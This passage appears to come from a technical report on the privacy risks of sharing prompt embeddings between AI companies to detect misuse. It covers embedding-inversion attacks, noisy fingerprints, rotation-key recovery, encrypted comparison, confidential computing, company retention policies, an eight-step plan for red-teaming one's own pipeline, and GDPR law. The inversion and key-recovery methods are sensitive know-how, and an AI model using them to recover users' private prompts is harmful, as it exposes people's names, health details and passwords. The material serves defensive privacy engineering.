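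The binary codes made reconstruction much less accurate, and adding noise made it less accurate still. In one example, the attack correctly described a non-profit bowling foundation when given the plain vector, but produced a text about a bank when given the binary code. Even so, a quarter of the noisy codes still yielded a text with much the same meaning as the original. The codes did almost nothing to hide the topic. They made the author harder to identify, but the macro-F1 of 0.17 was still well above the roughly 0.02 expected from random guessing.

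BinaryShield's fingerprints could leak more than these codes because they have three to twelve times as many bits, or less because BinaryShield redacts the prompt first. Hua and colleagues didn't try vec2text.

An attacker adapting vec2text to BinaryShield could start by replacing each 0 in the fingerprint with −1 and using the result as a rough embedding. If the original embedding's values follow a bell curve, the rough embedding's cosine similarity to the original is about 0.80 before BinaryShield flips any bits and 0.61 after it flips them at α = 2. Gaussian noise gives about 0.96 at σ = 0.01, which an adaptive attack has broken, and about 0.34 at σ = 0.1, which ruined search. BinaryShield falls between those two levels, and only a test with a retrained inverter would show how much text an attacker could recover.

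### What stronger randomisation costs

A company could choose a smaller α and flip more bits. The table combines Gill and colleagues' accuracy results with the calculated capacity of a 768-bit fingerprint. The last column shows how often the right entry ranked first in a log of 50,000 entries (100,000 at α = 2).

| α | Bits flipped | Capacity of 768 bits | F1 on paraphrases | Right entry ranked first |
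|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 9 bits | 0.65 | Not reported |
| 0.75 | 32% | 73 bits | Not reported | 14.2% |
| 1 | 27% | 123 bits | 0.80 | 44.1% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 242 bits | 0.90 | 72.6% |
| 2 | 12% | 363 bits | 0.94 | 79.2% |
| 3 | 5% | 557 bits | 0.95 | Not reported |

Full vectors ranked the right entry first 86.0% of the time in the log of 50,000. Lowering α from 2 to 1.5 reduces accuracy relatively little, but at α = 1 the service finds only about half as many attacks at the first attempt as it would with full vectors. The F1 of 0.65 at α = 0.25 is not useful, because declaring every pair a match would score 0.67 on the same test.

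The search results in the last column come from the longer fingerprints, whose capacity is four times the figure shown. At α = 0.75, they could carry about 290 bits, even though the search succeeded only 14% of the time. At α = 0.1, the search never ranked the right entry first, yet the worst-case budget for all 3,072 bits was 307.

Hua and colleagues started instead with a budget of ε = 16 for a whole 256-bit code, under a relaxed form of the guarantee, and calculated that 46.1% of the bits would have to flip. Search then kept only 5.7% of its normal quality, even after a more precise comparison re-ranked the 3,000 best candidates.

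Adding noise before taking the signs worked much better for search than randomised response, because the noise mostly flips the signs of numbers close to zero, while randomised response flips all signs with equal probability. With Gaussian noise at the same nominal ε and 2,000 candidates to re-rank, search kept 99.2% of its quality. But the guarantee is weaker, because that ε limits only how well a recipient can distinguish prompts whose vectors are close together. A monitor could use the same approach to get more accuracy from a given number of flips, but the fingerprints would still reveal the topic.

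### What redaction protects and what it misses

Redaction is the only step in BinaryShield that can remove a detail completely. The clinic's prompt becomes "Draft a letter telling [PERSON] that her biopsy was positive," so the encoder never receives the name. No inverter can recover "Maria Lopez" from the fingerprint, however well it handles the random flips. Guessing names from a list of patients also fails, because every name produces the same redacted text.

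This protection depends on the software finding the name. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some personal details but don't report how often. It found people's names more often than any other item in their attack prompts. But many jailbreaks ask a model to play a named character, so that count is weak evidence of how reliably the software finds real users' names in the harmless prompts that a monitor flags by mistake. A password or a product's code name is probably harder to detect because it has no standard form.

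Redaction also leaves most of the meaning, since the monitor needs it. The clinic's fingerprint still represents a letter about a positive biopsy, and a recipient who suspected this could test for it. The remaining details can also identify the subject, as Beková and Alves found with film descriptions. Colleagues could easily recognise "the head of our [LOCATION] office, who is on sick leave."

Removing names can also hide evidence that a monitor needs. If several accounts ask for help with harassing the same person, that person's name links the requests. After redaction, the prompts look no more related than similar requests about different people.

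## Comparing prompts under encryption or in isolated hardware

A recipient can keep a noisy vector or a fingerprint for years and try each new attack on it. Companies can avoid this by never giving the recipient a readable vector. They can compare encrypted vectors, or compare plain ones inside hardware that outsiders can't look into, and release only the result. Schemes that need less computation disguise the vectors with a secret key, but the simplest of these are easy to undo.

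### Secret scaling and secret rotation

One scheme multiplies every vector by the same secret number. Matching still works because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, but an attacker can remove the scaling. If the secret number is 7, the toy vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) becomes (5.6, 4.2, 0), which has length 7. Dividing by that length recovers the original. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, therefore treat secret scaling as equivalent to no defence.

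Rotating every vector in the same secret way looks stronger, because it changes every number. Write the rotation as a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I. The dot product of two rotated vectors is then

(Qx) · (Qx′) = xᵀQᵀQx′ = x · x′

Rotating embeddings with a secret key preserves every distance and similarity score, so a database can search the rotated vectors without the key. However, someone who steals the vectors can also see which prompts are alike. If the thief knows the texts behind some of the vectors, they can work out the key with much the same calculation that ALGEN uses to translate between encoders.

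For an encoder with 1,024 dimensions, this takes about 1,024 known pairs, provided no known vector is a combination of the others. A laptop can do the calculation in seconds. A recipient who is also a customer could create the pairs by sending 1,024 varied prompts.

A smaller number of pairs still reveals part of every hidden vector, because each pair gives the exact similarity between the hidden prompt and one known text. If the known vectors pointed in random directions, 256 pairs would recover a partial vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to the true one. Real embeddings tend to cluster in fewer directions, so 256 pairs would probably reveal more. Vec2vec, which aligns two sets of vectors by their shape, needs no pairs. Giving each prompt its own rotation would defeat these attacks but would also make the vectors impossible to compare.

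### Storing other vectors in place of the prompt's own

Feng and colleagues propose a different defence, SHAQ, for databases that an outside company hosts. A language model reads each document and writes ten short queries that someone might use to find it. The database stores the embeddings of these "shadow queries" in random order and never receives the document's own embedding. A separate list records which document each embedding belongs to. When someone searches for the document, the embedding of their query should be close to at least one of the ten.

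Feng and colleagues tested SHAQ on ten public datasets, with every document cut to 32 tokens. SHAQ changed search quality (NDCG@10) by −0.07 to +0.04. It lowered the ROUGE-1 score (single-word overlap) of vec2text's reconstructions from 0.69–0.98 without protection to 0.21–0.33.

They also tested an attacker who knows how SHAQ works. This attacker takes one stored vector, finds the nine most similar to it, reconstructs all ten queries and asks the same language model to piece the document together. The average ROUGE-1 rose only from 0.27 to 0.34, with a maximum of 0.45.

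These scores understate what a recipient could learn. They are based on how closely the reconstruction matches the original document, so an attacker who recovers a shadow query perfectly still gets a low score if the query is worded differently from the document. Short questions are among the easiest texts to invert, and one of the paper's examples is a question about whether a particular protein reduces tumours in multiple myeloma. Together, the ten queries contained between 48% and 80% of a document's tokens, depending on the dataset. For the clinic's prompt, at least one query would probably mention Maria Lopez or her biopsy.

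The attacker also had to guess which vectors belonged together. Feng and colleagues didn't test an attacker who had stolen the list linking vectors to documents and so wouldn't have to guess. A monitor using SHAQ would need to run a language model on every prompt and store ten vectors for each.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets someone do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose company A has the prompt "How do I pick a lock?" and company B has "Ways to open a door without its key". The prompts' toy vectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), leaving out the third dimension, which is zero for both. Multiplying them by 10 gives whole numbers, (8, 6) and (6, 8).

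Here, [8] means the number 8 encrypted so that only A can decrypt it. In the Paillier scheme (1999), anyone can add two encrypted numbers or multiply an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

1. A sends [8] and [6] to B.
2. B multiplies them by its own numbers, 6 and 8, which gives [48] and [48].
3. B adds the results and returns [96].
4. A decrypts 96 and divides by 100 to undo the scaling, which gives 0.96.

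B learns nothing about A's prompt, and A learns only the similarity score. Encryption also adds fresh randomness each time, so B can't recognise a repeated number.

Secure two-party computation can get the same result by splitting numbers between two servers. A splits 8 into 3 + 5 and 6 into 11 − 5, then sends (3, 11) to one server and (5, −5) to the other. Both servers know the vector of a known attack, (6, 8). The first calculates 3 × 6 + 11 × 8 = 106 and the second calculates 5 × 6 − 5 × 8 = −10, which add up to 96. Real systems choose the pieces at random from a huge range and wrap around at its end, so one piece reveals nothing by itself. If the second vector is secret too, the servers need extra messages and random numbers prepared in advance. The protection disappears if the two servers pool their pieces.

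The main drawback of encrypted search is the computing time and space it requires. Paillier encryption with a 2,048-bit key turns each number into 512 bytes, so an embedding of 1,024 numbers grows from 4 kilobytes to 512 kilobytes. Comparing it with a million stored prompts takes about a billion encrypted multiplications. If each takes a tenth of a millisecond, a rough estimate for one search is 28 hours on a single processor core, compared with about a second for plain vectors. Newer schemes need much less time and space because they pack thousands of numbers into each encrypted message and process them together.

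Ordinary search engines save time by checking only the group of vectors nearest to the query. This shortcut is risky with encrypted queries because B could infer the topic of A's query from the group A asks it to search.

### What the answers reveal

Encryption hides the vectors but not the result of comparing them, so anyone who can compare prompts can test guesses about what they say. Exact scores reveal even more, because one party can use them to work out the other's whole vector. Suppose A doesn't know B's vector, (u, v). If A sends (1, 0) and gets a score of 0.6, then u is 0.6. If A then sends (0.8, 0.6) and gets 0.8u + 0.6v = 0.96, then v is 0.8.

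If the vectors have 1,024 dimensions, A needs 1,024 such queries. If B compares each query with a million stored prompts and returns every score, those queries reveal all million vectors, and A can then run vec2text on them. B can't easily notice this, because the encryption also hides whether A is asking about known attacks or probing for private data.

B should therefore return less than the exact score.

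A similarity threshold that returns only "match" or "no match" reveals at most one bit of information per comparison. If only one comparison in 1,000 is a match, each answer reveals about 0.011 bits on average. But an attacker who uses wordings close to the threshold can learn nearly a full bit from each answer. A short prompt may contain only about 160 bits of information, so a limit of several thousand queries wouldn't rule out recovering it. Checking a threshold under encryption also takes more computation than calculating a dot product, because it requires more than addition and multiplication.

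B could report only how many prompts match, and withhold any number below 10. But if A can also submit prompts to B's service, it can send nine matching prompts itself. B would then report a count only if somebody else had sent one too. Adding random noise to the count helps, since noise of about 10 would obscure any one person's prompt but hardly affect a count of 10,000. This is differential privacy applied to the count, and it reduces accuracy much less than adding noise to vectors, because one prompt changes the count by only 1. However, a noisy count can reveal a large network of accounts but not a single dangerous request.

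**Query limits.** A can average out the noise by asking the same question repeatedly, so counts need a query limit as well. The limit has to cover all of a partner's accounts combined, and rewordings of a question must count toward the same limit as the original.

### Comparing prompts in isolated hardware

Confidential computing lets a program work on readable data inside a protected part of a computer. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) compares this protected area, called a trusted execution environment, to a vault built into the processor and graphics chip. Before sending any data, a company uses remote attestation to check which program is running inside:

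1. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. It signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer installed.
3. The company checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has already inspected.
4. If both are correct, the company releases the key that unlocks its prompts.

Two AI companies could agree on a program that compares their prompts, reports only matches with an approved list of attacks, and deletes everything else. The program could use plain vectors or the text itself, so the companies wouldn't need to add noise. They could also check that the program enforces the agreed query limit.

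Running the comparison in isolated hardware adds much less overhead than calculating with encrypted numbers. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a system for running language models on commercially available Intel and Nvidia hardware. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the system added less than 10% to the time the graphics card needed to process a request. That figure doesn't include the overhead of the hardware's own isolation features.

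According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. Someone who steals the manufacturer's signing key or finds a flaw in the chip may be able to fake the attestation or read the data.

Attestation also shows only which program is running, and that program may contain a back door. *Is private inference real yet?* reviewed several services that offer attested AI models. In May 2026, one was running development software that let its operator log in remotely. The attested program included this access, so the attestation was accurate but the data was still exposed. The service from near-ai, another provider, did better because it publishes each software change in a public record, and the reviewed client program does not connect until someone has approved the change.

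### How Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over keeping prompts

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose different ways to look for misuse across many requests. Their announcements don't mention embeddings, so they are not evidence that either company shares them.

Since June 9, Anthropic has kept prompts and responses from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of most business customers that previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of why. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags one. Each time they do, it is recorded in a log that they can't alter.

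According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of the rule. So did the ARC Prize Foundation, which would have had to expose its private test questions. In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic said it had expected this reaction but considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

On August 19, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which reviews related requests together without showing them to its staff. The data stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI receives only its category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert. According to OpenAI's *pacing our model development*, the software discards the data after analysing it and keeps only these signals.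 The one exception, required by law, is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for its staff to review.

A category and a severity reveal very little about a prompt. With 20 categories and five severity levels, for example, each signal would contain less than 7 bits, compared with up to 363 for a BinaryShield fingerprint. But OpenAI decides what the software looks for, and a very narrow category would reveal much more about the prompts it flagged, so customers need to know what the categories are and when they change.

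Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's position. In September, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until the system is ready.

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
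|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data is | With Anthropic or a cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | With the customer, or encrypted in OpenAI's storage |
| What the AI company's staff see | Some conversations, mainly flagged ones | No content, if the customer chooses fully automated review | Category and severity |
| Who investigates | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI decides whether to act on the account |
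| Announced timing | In force since June 2026 | Gradual release from autumn 2026 | Early tests in August 2026, with release planned to begin in September |

The two newer systems still need software that can read the prompts. As *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out, a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't mean the company's systems can't. Neither company had explained how its software would read data its staff couldn't. OpenAI planned to publish a technical white paper in September, and any company considering Private Safety Processing should ask to see it.

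Isolated hardware could help here. On November 25, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot of Private Inference with a small group of customers. According to OpenAI's product page, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), Private Inference uses confidential computing to isolate customers' data while the model runs. It was still an early alpha version, with no published price. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given no date for a general release.

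OpenAI's package for businesses includes Private Inference, which protects prompts while the model answers them, and Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across requests. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't say that the safety software runs in isolated hardware, so customers can't assume that it does.

### Harder investigations and appeals

Hiding prompts from the AI company makes alerts harder to investigate. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later asks about remote access and what security tools can detect. The person could be an attacker or a security tester with permission. Someone who read both conversations might be able to tell which, but OpenAI's staff would see only a category and a severity.

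The customer therefore has to do much of the work. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a customer's own security team will have to handle the alerts. Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storing and transferring the data.

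This arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, for example when someone has stolen an employee's login. If the customer is the attacker, an alert reveals that its activity has been detected. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic also receives a signal. OpenAI receives one and can act on it, but can't read the evidence unless the customer agrees to share it.

Attacks that involve several customers are another difficulty. If each customer's data has its own encryption key, the monitor needs access to all of those keys to compare the prompts, or the customers need some form of encrypted comparison. Neither company has explained how its system would handle this. The announcements also don't describe comparing prompts between AI companies.

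Appeals can also reduce privacy, because a customer flagged by mistake may have to share the relevant prompts to challenge OpenAI's decision. OpenAI would also need to know that the customer hadn't edited the prompts. It could keep a hash of each original prompt and compare it with a hash of the prompt the customer later provides. A plain hash would let OpenAI test guesses about the prompt, so the customer should add a long random number to each prompt before hashing it, and reveal that number only during an appeal.

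Outsiders have had little chance to check these designs. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that nobody outside OpenAI could verify its central claim before the white paper appeared. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* found that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

An audit would soon be out of date if the software kept changing. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals and responses to incidents. A safety team may need to change its detection software within hours of finding a new attack. With attestation, every change produces a new hash, and customers must inspect the new version, trust someone else to inspect it, or stop sending data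 until the inspection is finished.

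## Testing a monitoring pipeline before anything is shared

Published attacks on embeddings use other people's encoders, prompts and settings, so a company that wants to share embeddings needs to attack its own pipeline first. The eight steps below show how a hypothetical AI company could do this, using invented figures. Its service handles 50 million prompts a month, and one in 10,000 is part of an attack. Its monitor catches 90% of the attack prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so each month it flags 4,500 attack prompts and about 500,000 harmless ones. The company wants to send an embedding of every flagged prompt to two other AI companies, which will compare the embeddings with their own traffic. Its software will first replace names with placeholders and add noise to the vectors.

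The partners would receive about a million vectors in two months, more than 99% of them from people who did nothing wrong. Those people would bear nearly all of the privacy risk, so the tests have to measure what could happen to them.

### Step 1: List every shared field

This company's partners receive the vector along with the time, the country, the tools used, the reason for the flag and a code that stands for the account. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of EU privacy regulators, recommend first mapping the data and any outside information that recipients hold or could obtain.

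Metadata can identify someone even if nobody decodes a vector. If the flagged prompts arrive evenly over a 30-day month, about 82% of them will be the only flagged prompt in that second. An employer that logs when its staff contact the AI service could use an exact timestamp to pick out one employee's record. Rounding timestamps to the day would give about 17,000 records the same date.

Account codes are risky too. The EDPB gives the example of websites that send an advertising company a code for each visitor but no names. The visitors are still identifiable because the advertising company can track each one across sites and treat them differently from other visitors. The AI company should leave out the account code unless the monitor needs it to link prompts. A test that covers only the vectors would miss both problems.

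### Step 2: Name the recipients and what each can do

Both partners do their own matching, so both have the encoder and can make unlimited known pairs of text and embedding. The company should also list the database provider that stores the vectors, any employee who could copy them, and anyone who might break into a partner's systems. The EDPB includes rogue employees and cybercriminals among the people who may matter, and cautions against assuming that a recipient has no motive. It adds that a business partner without the skill to identify anyone could hire a firm that has it.

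A contract that forbids partners from reconstructing prompts is useful, but the company's tests shouldn't assume that everyone will obey it. If partners have the encoder and the company tests an attacker without it, a good result is weak evidence that prompts are safe from a partner's employee who breaks the contract. The test attacker should have everything the best-equipped recipient has, including anything two partners could learn by pooling their records.

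### Step 3: Draw test prompts and plant secrets in them

The company draws test prompts at random from those its monitor flags and sorts them by length and type. This sample includes résumés, letters and health questions that the monitor flagged by mistake. A public collection of jailbreaks would be easier to obtain but would contain few of these, so a pipeline could pass a test based on it and still expose the people who most need protection.

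Next, the company replaces any real secrets in the prompts, such as names, passwords or product code names, with fake ones. Software can then search the reconstructions for the fake secrets, so no employee has to read a user's real ones to score the test.

The choice of secrets affects the result. If the company draws surnames at random from a list of 5,000, an inverter that gets no information from the vectors will get about one in 5,000 right. An inverter might guess a common name such as "John Smith", and it may fail to write a very strange name even though it could recover a real person's name. The inverter should also train on other texts that contain the listed surnames, since an attacker could train on a staff directory.

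The company should also keep all prompts from one account in either the training data or the test data, not both. Otherwise, the inverter may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts, which would make the attack look stronger than it is.

### Step 4: Train inverters on the protected vectors

The inverter's training vectors need the same redaction, noise and rounding as the ones the company will share. Training it on clean vectors can make a weak protection look strong, as happened with small Gaussian noise.

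The company should try several attacks, including one that re-embeds its guesses and one that removes noise. It can start with whichever takes the least compute. Elaasar and Lopes needed 4 to 15 hours on five graphics cards to train vec2text's first-guess model, and 28 to 48 hours to train its corrector. If the first-guess model recovers planted secrets, the company can redesign the protection before training the corrector or trying other attacks.

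A low score may mean only that the attack is poor. Two controls help to tell:

- The company runs each attack on unprotected vectors, where it should recover many short prompts. If it doesn't, its failure on protected vectors shows nothing.
- The company gives the inverter vectors that belong to other prompts. Anything the inverter still gets right comes from guesswork.

Training each inverter several times from different random starting values would also show how much the result depends on luck.

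Suppose the company's best attack produces these results.

| Type of prompt | Mean BLEU | Exact matches | Planted secrets recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions with a code name | 9 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Short messages naming a person | 12 | 0 of 300 | 9 of 300 |
| Prompts with a pasted password | 5 | 0 of 300 | 3 of 300 |
| Résumés and cover letters | 3 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

The attack recovered 3% of the names in short messages. If those messages make up a fifth of the million vectors, a partner could recover about 6,000 names. A summary that gave only the average BLEU of about 7 and the lack of exact matches in 1,200 trials would be accurate, but readers could conclude that the pipeline had clearly passed.

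The company should then find out how the names got through. Suppose the redaction software missed 24 of the 300 names, including all nine that the attack recovered. The attack would then have recovered more than a third of the names that reached the encoder. Better redaction would help, since the noise would offer little protection for names the software missed.

#### What zero recoveries can prove

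The attack recovered no secrets from the short questions, but the true rate may still be above zero. If an attack recovers a share p of all such prompts, the chance that it fails on all n test prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true recovery rate were higher than about 1%, 300 trials would produce at least one recovery more than 95% of the time.

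| Trials with no recoveries | Highest plausible rate | Prompts in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

So even if the company had recovered nothing from 300 prompts drawn from all its flagged traffic, an attacker might recover up to 10,000 of the million. At least 9,900 of those could come from harmless users. The nine recoveries from short messages also understate the possible harm. By the same kind of calculation, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%, or 10,000 names among 200,000 messages.

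The formula holds only if the test prompts are independent. If all 300 came from ten templates, the test may provide little more information than ten independent trials, for which the limit is 26%. The limit also applies only to the attack the company ran, so a better attack could exceed it.

Larger tests are practical. Elaasar and Lopes' attack takes about four seconds per text, so inverting 300,000 vectors would take two weeks on one graphics card. A more thorough search would take longer.

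### Step 5: Run candidate tests

A recipient might find a name by guessing even if an inverter fails to write it. So for each planted name, the company ranks 1,000 candidate names against the shared vector, as in the earlier warning-letter example. The right name would come first by chance in 0.1% of trials.

The test recipient should know a prompt's exact wording in some trials and only its general subject in others. Without the exact-wording trials, the test could miss a serious leak, since standard letters and common questions are easy to guess word for word. The recipient should also embed its guesses without noise if a real partner could. If the live pipeline might send 100 copies of a prompt, or 100 versions that differ by a full stop, the test should include them so that the recipient can average out the noise.

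The company should also test whether the recipient can recognize whole questions. For example, it could take a list of 10,000 common questions about health and relationships and count how many the recipient correctly finds among the shared vectors. Any useful monitor lets partners guess some things about the prompts, so the company needs to decide before the test what they may learn, for example that a prompt concerns an illness but not whose illness it is.

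### Step 6: Train attribute classifiers

The company trains classifiers to predict sensitive facts from the shared records, first with the metadata alone and then with the vectors added. Suppose 4% of the flagged prompts come from health care workers, and each classifier picks the 1,000 prompts most likely to be theirs. A random pick of 1,000 would include about 40 prompts from health care workers. The classifier with only metadata finds 90, and the one with both finds 460. Sharing the vectors therefore makes these prompts much easier to pick out, which a comparison of overall accuracy could hide.

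The EDPB describes a related comparison for deciding whether an inference relies on a person's own data. An analyst produces two versions of the protected data, one from the full original and one from a copy without that person's records. If both versions support the inference equally well, it comes from general patterns, but if the inference works only when the person's records are included, the protected data reveals something about that person.

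### Step 7: Measure detection at the same settings

The company now measures how well its partners can find attacks, using the same redaction, noise and threshold as in the privacy tests. Matching might find 30% of reworded attacks at a noise level that stops the recovery of names, and 85% with less noise. If the company reports the privacy result from one setting and the detection result from the other, it describes a combination that neither setting provides.

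The detection test also has to reflect the scale of live traffic. If a partner compares 500,000 vectors with 10 million of its own prompts, it makes five trillion comparisons. Even a rate of one false match per billion comparisons would produce 5,000 false alarms.

The most important measure is how many attacks the partners catch that they would otherwise miss. The company should compare that number with the result of sharing less. For example, a second classifier that removed 95% of the harmless prompts before sharing would reduce them from 500,000 a month to 25,000. If the partners still caught nearly as many attacks, the company would have no good reason to share the other 475,000.

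### Step 8: Repeat when something changes

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the encoder, the redaction software, the noise or the list of recipients, and whenever someone publishes a stronger attack. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment because identifying people tends to become easier over time, and it expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost further.

New attacks also work on old vectors that a recipient has kept, so testing only the current version of the pipeline could miss the most exposed records. The company should save a set of test vectors from every version so that it can measure what a new attack would recover from data it can no longer retract.

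### When the law treats a vector as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently, even without learning their name. The test considers only methods that someone is reasonably likely to use, so data can count as anonymous even if the chance of identification is above zero, provided it is insignificant in practice.

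Whether data counts as personal can differ between the company that sends it and the one that receives it. The main case is *EDPS v SRB*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, a practice called pseudonymisation. Some of the people who had commented complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB hadn't told them their comments would be shared.

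The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a summary for the press, sets out three findings that bear on shared prompts:

- Personal opinions relate to the people who express them, with no need for a separate analysis of their content or purpose. Many prompts contain such opinions.
- Pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in every case. A recipient that really can't identify the authors may hold data that is anonymous from its point of view.
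- The duty to inform people depends on whether the data was personal for the organisation that collected it. The SRB therefore had to tell the authors about Deloitte, whatever Deloitte could work out.

The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies its reasoning to the GDPR. Under the draft guidelines, the two partners would struggle to argue that the vectors are anonymous. A dataset clearly meant to evaluate a specific person is a simple case of personal data, and the partners want the vectors to find and ban attackers. A central body that compares vectors on the company's behalf would have to treat them as personal data if the company does. The company also can't rely on a contract alone, since the guidelines don't treat a contractual ban as equal to a legal one.

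An attack can count as successful even if it identifies only one person in a large dataset. The EDPB makes an exception where the attacker can't tell which result is right, such as when a method infers one employee's salary correctly but doesn't indicate whose. That exception is little help with plain embeddings, because an attacker with the encoder can re-embed each reconstruction and check which ones match the original vectors. If some of the vectors are personal data and the company doesn't handle them separately, the whole dataset counts as personal data. A test that leaves a 1% recovery rate plausible therefore can't show that the risk is insignificant for everyone in the dataset.

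The rules may still change. The guidelines are a draft that was open to public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data. White (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) reports that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the current definition, and that the European Parliament had yet to settle its position. The member states' text would also clarify pseudonymisation and when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

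In guidance from their joint conference, DSK (2025), German regulators warn that systems using embeddings and vector databases to find documents for a language model create new data protection problems. The guidance concentrates on these systems, not on the exchange of flagged prompts.

In the United States, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to users' communications. De Mello Barreto lists several exceptions, including consent and protecting the provider's rights and property. Companies usually seek consent through their privacy policies, though critics often question whether that is enough.

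A company with users in the EU should therefore assume that its shared vectors are personal data. The GDPR doesn't forbid sharing them, but the company needs a legal basis, has to tell users who receives the data, and must meet extra conditions for sensitive subjects such as health. It also shouldn't tell users that the vectors are "anonymous" if those users are still identifiable.

### Storing and deleting the vectors

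Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention limits suited to the text behind the embeddings. If the company deletes a prompt after 30 days, it should delete the vector by then too, including copies in backups, search indexes and partners' systems. At 500,000 new vectors a month, a one-year limit would leave about 6 million exposed at any time, compared with 500,000 under a 30-day limit. At a 1% recovery rate, a thief could recover 60,000 prompts instead of 5,000.

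People flagged by mistake need a faster remedy. Each shared record should have a random number, so that the company can tell its partners to delete the record as soon as a review clears the user. For government-mandated monitoring, de Mello Barreto suggests banning bulk transfers of unflagged conversations, deleting data after a set period unless a warrant preserves it, and letting users sue if their data is improperly accessed or shared.

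OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, added an entry called "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" to the 2025 edition of its Top 10 risks for language model applications. The entry lists embedding inversion, along with unauthorised access, leaks between groups that share a database, and poisoned data. OWASP recommends detailed access permissions, strict separation between different users' data, and search logs that nobody can alter. OWASP doesn't set an acceptable recovery rate, so following its advice can't replace the tests.

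The company should control who can add vectors as carefully as it controls who can read them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small amount of malicious text in a database can control what a search system returns. Someone who added the vector of an ordinary question to a monitor's list of known attacks could get innocent users flagged. The company should also store the encoder, the key that generates the noise and the account list separately from the vectors, so that one stolen password doesn't give a thief all of them.

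The breach plan has to cover theft of the encoder as well as theft of the vectors. If a company treated its vectors as anonymous because the encoder was secret, theft of the encoder could make the people who wrote the original text identifiable. The EDPB says that after such an incident, the company should work out whether it has to notify anyone. Under the GDPR, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

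The company can estimate the harm by running its best attack on the saved test vectors from the same version of the pipeline, which avoids decoding real users' prompts a second time. The company should also have its partners delete their copies, and advise users to change any password they may have pasted into a prompt.

Planted secrets can also reveal an unnoticed breach. The company could add fake prompts to the live feed, each containing the password to an unused account, with different passwords for each partner. The redaction software would have to let these passwords through. If anyone logs in to one of the accounts, the company knows that someone has decoded a vector and which partner's copy it came from.
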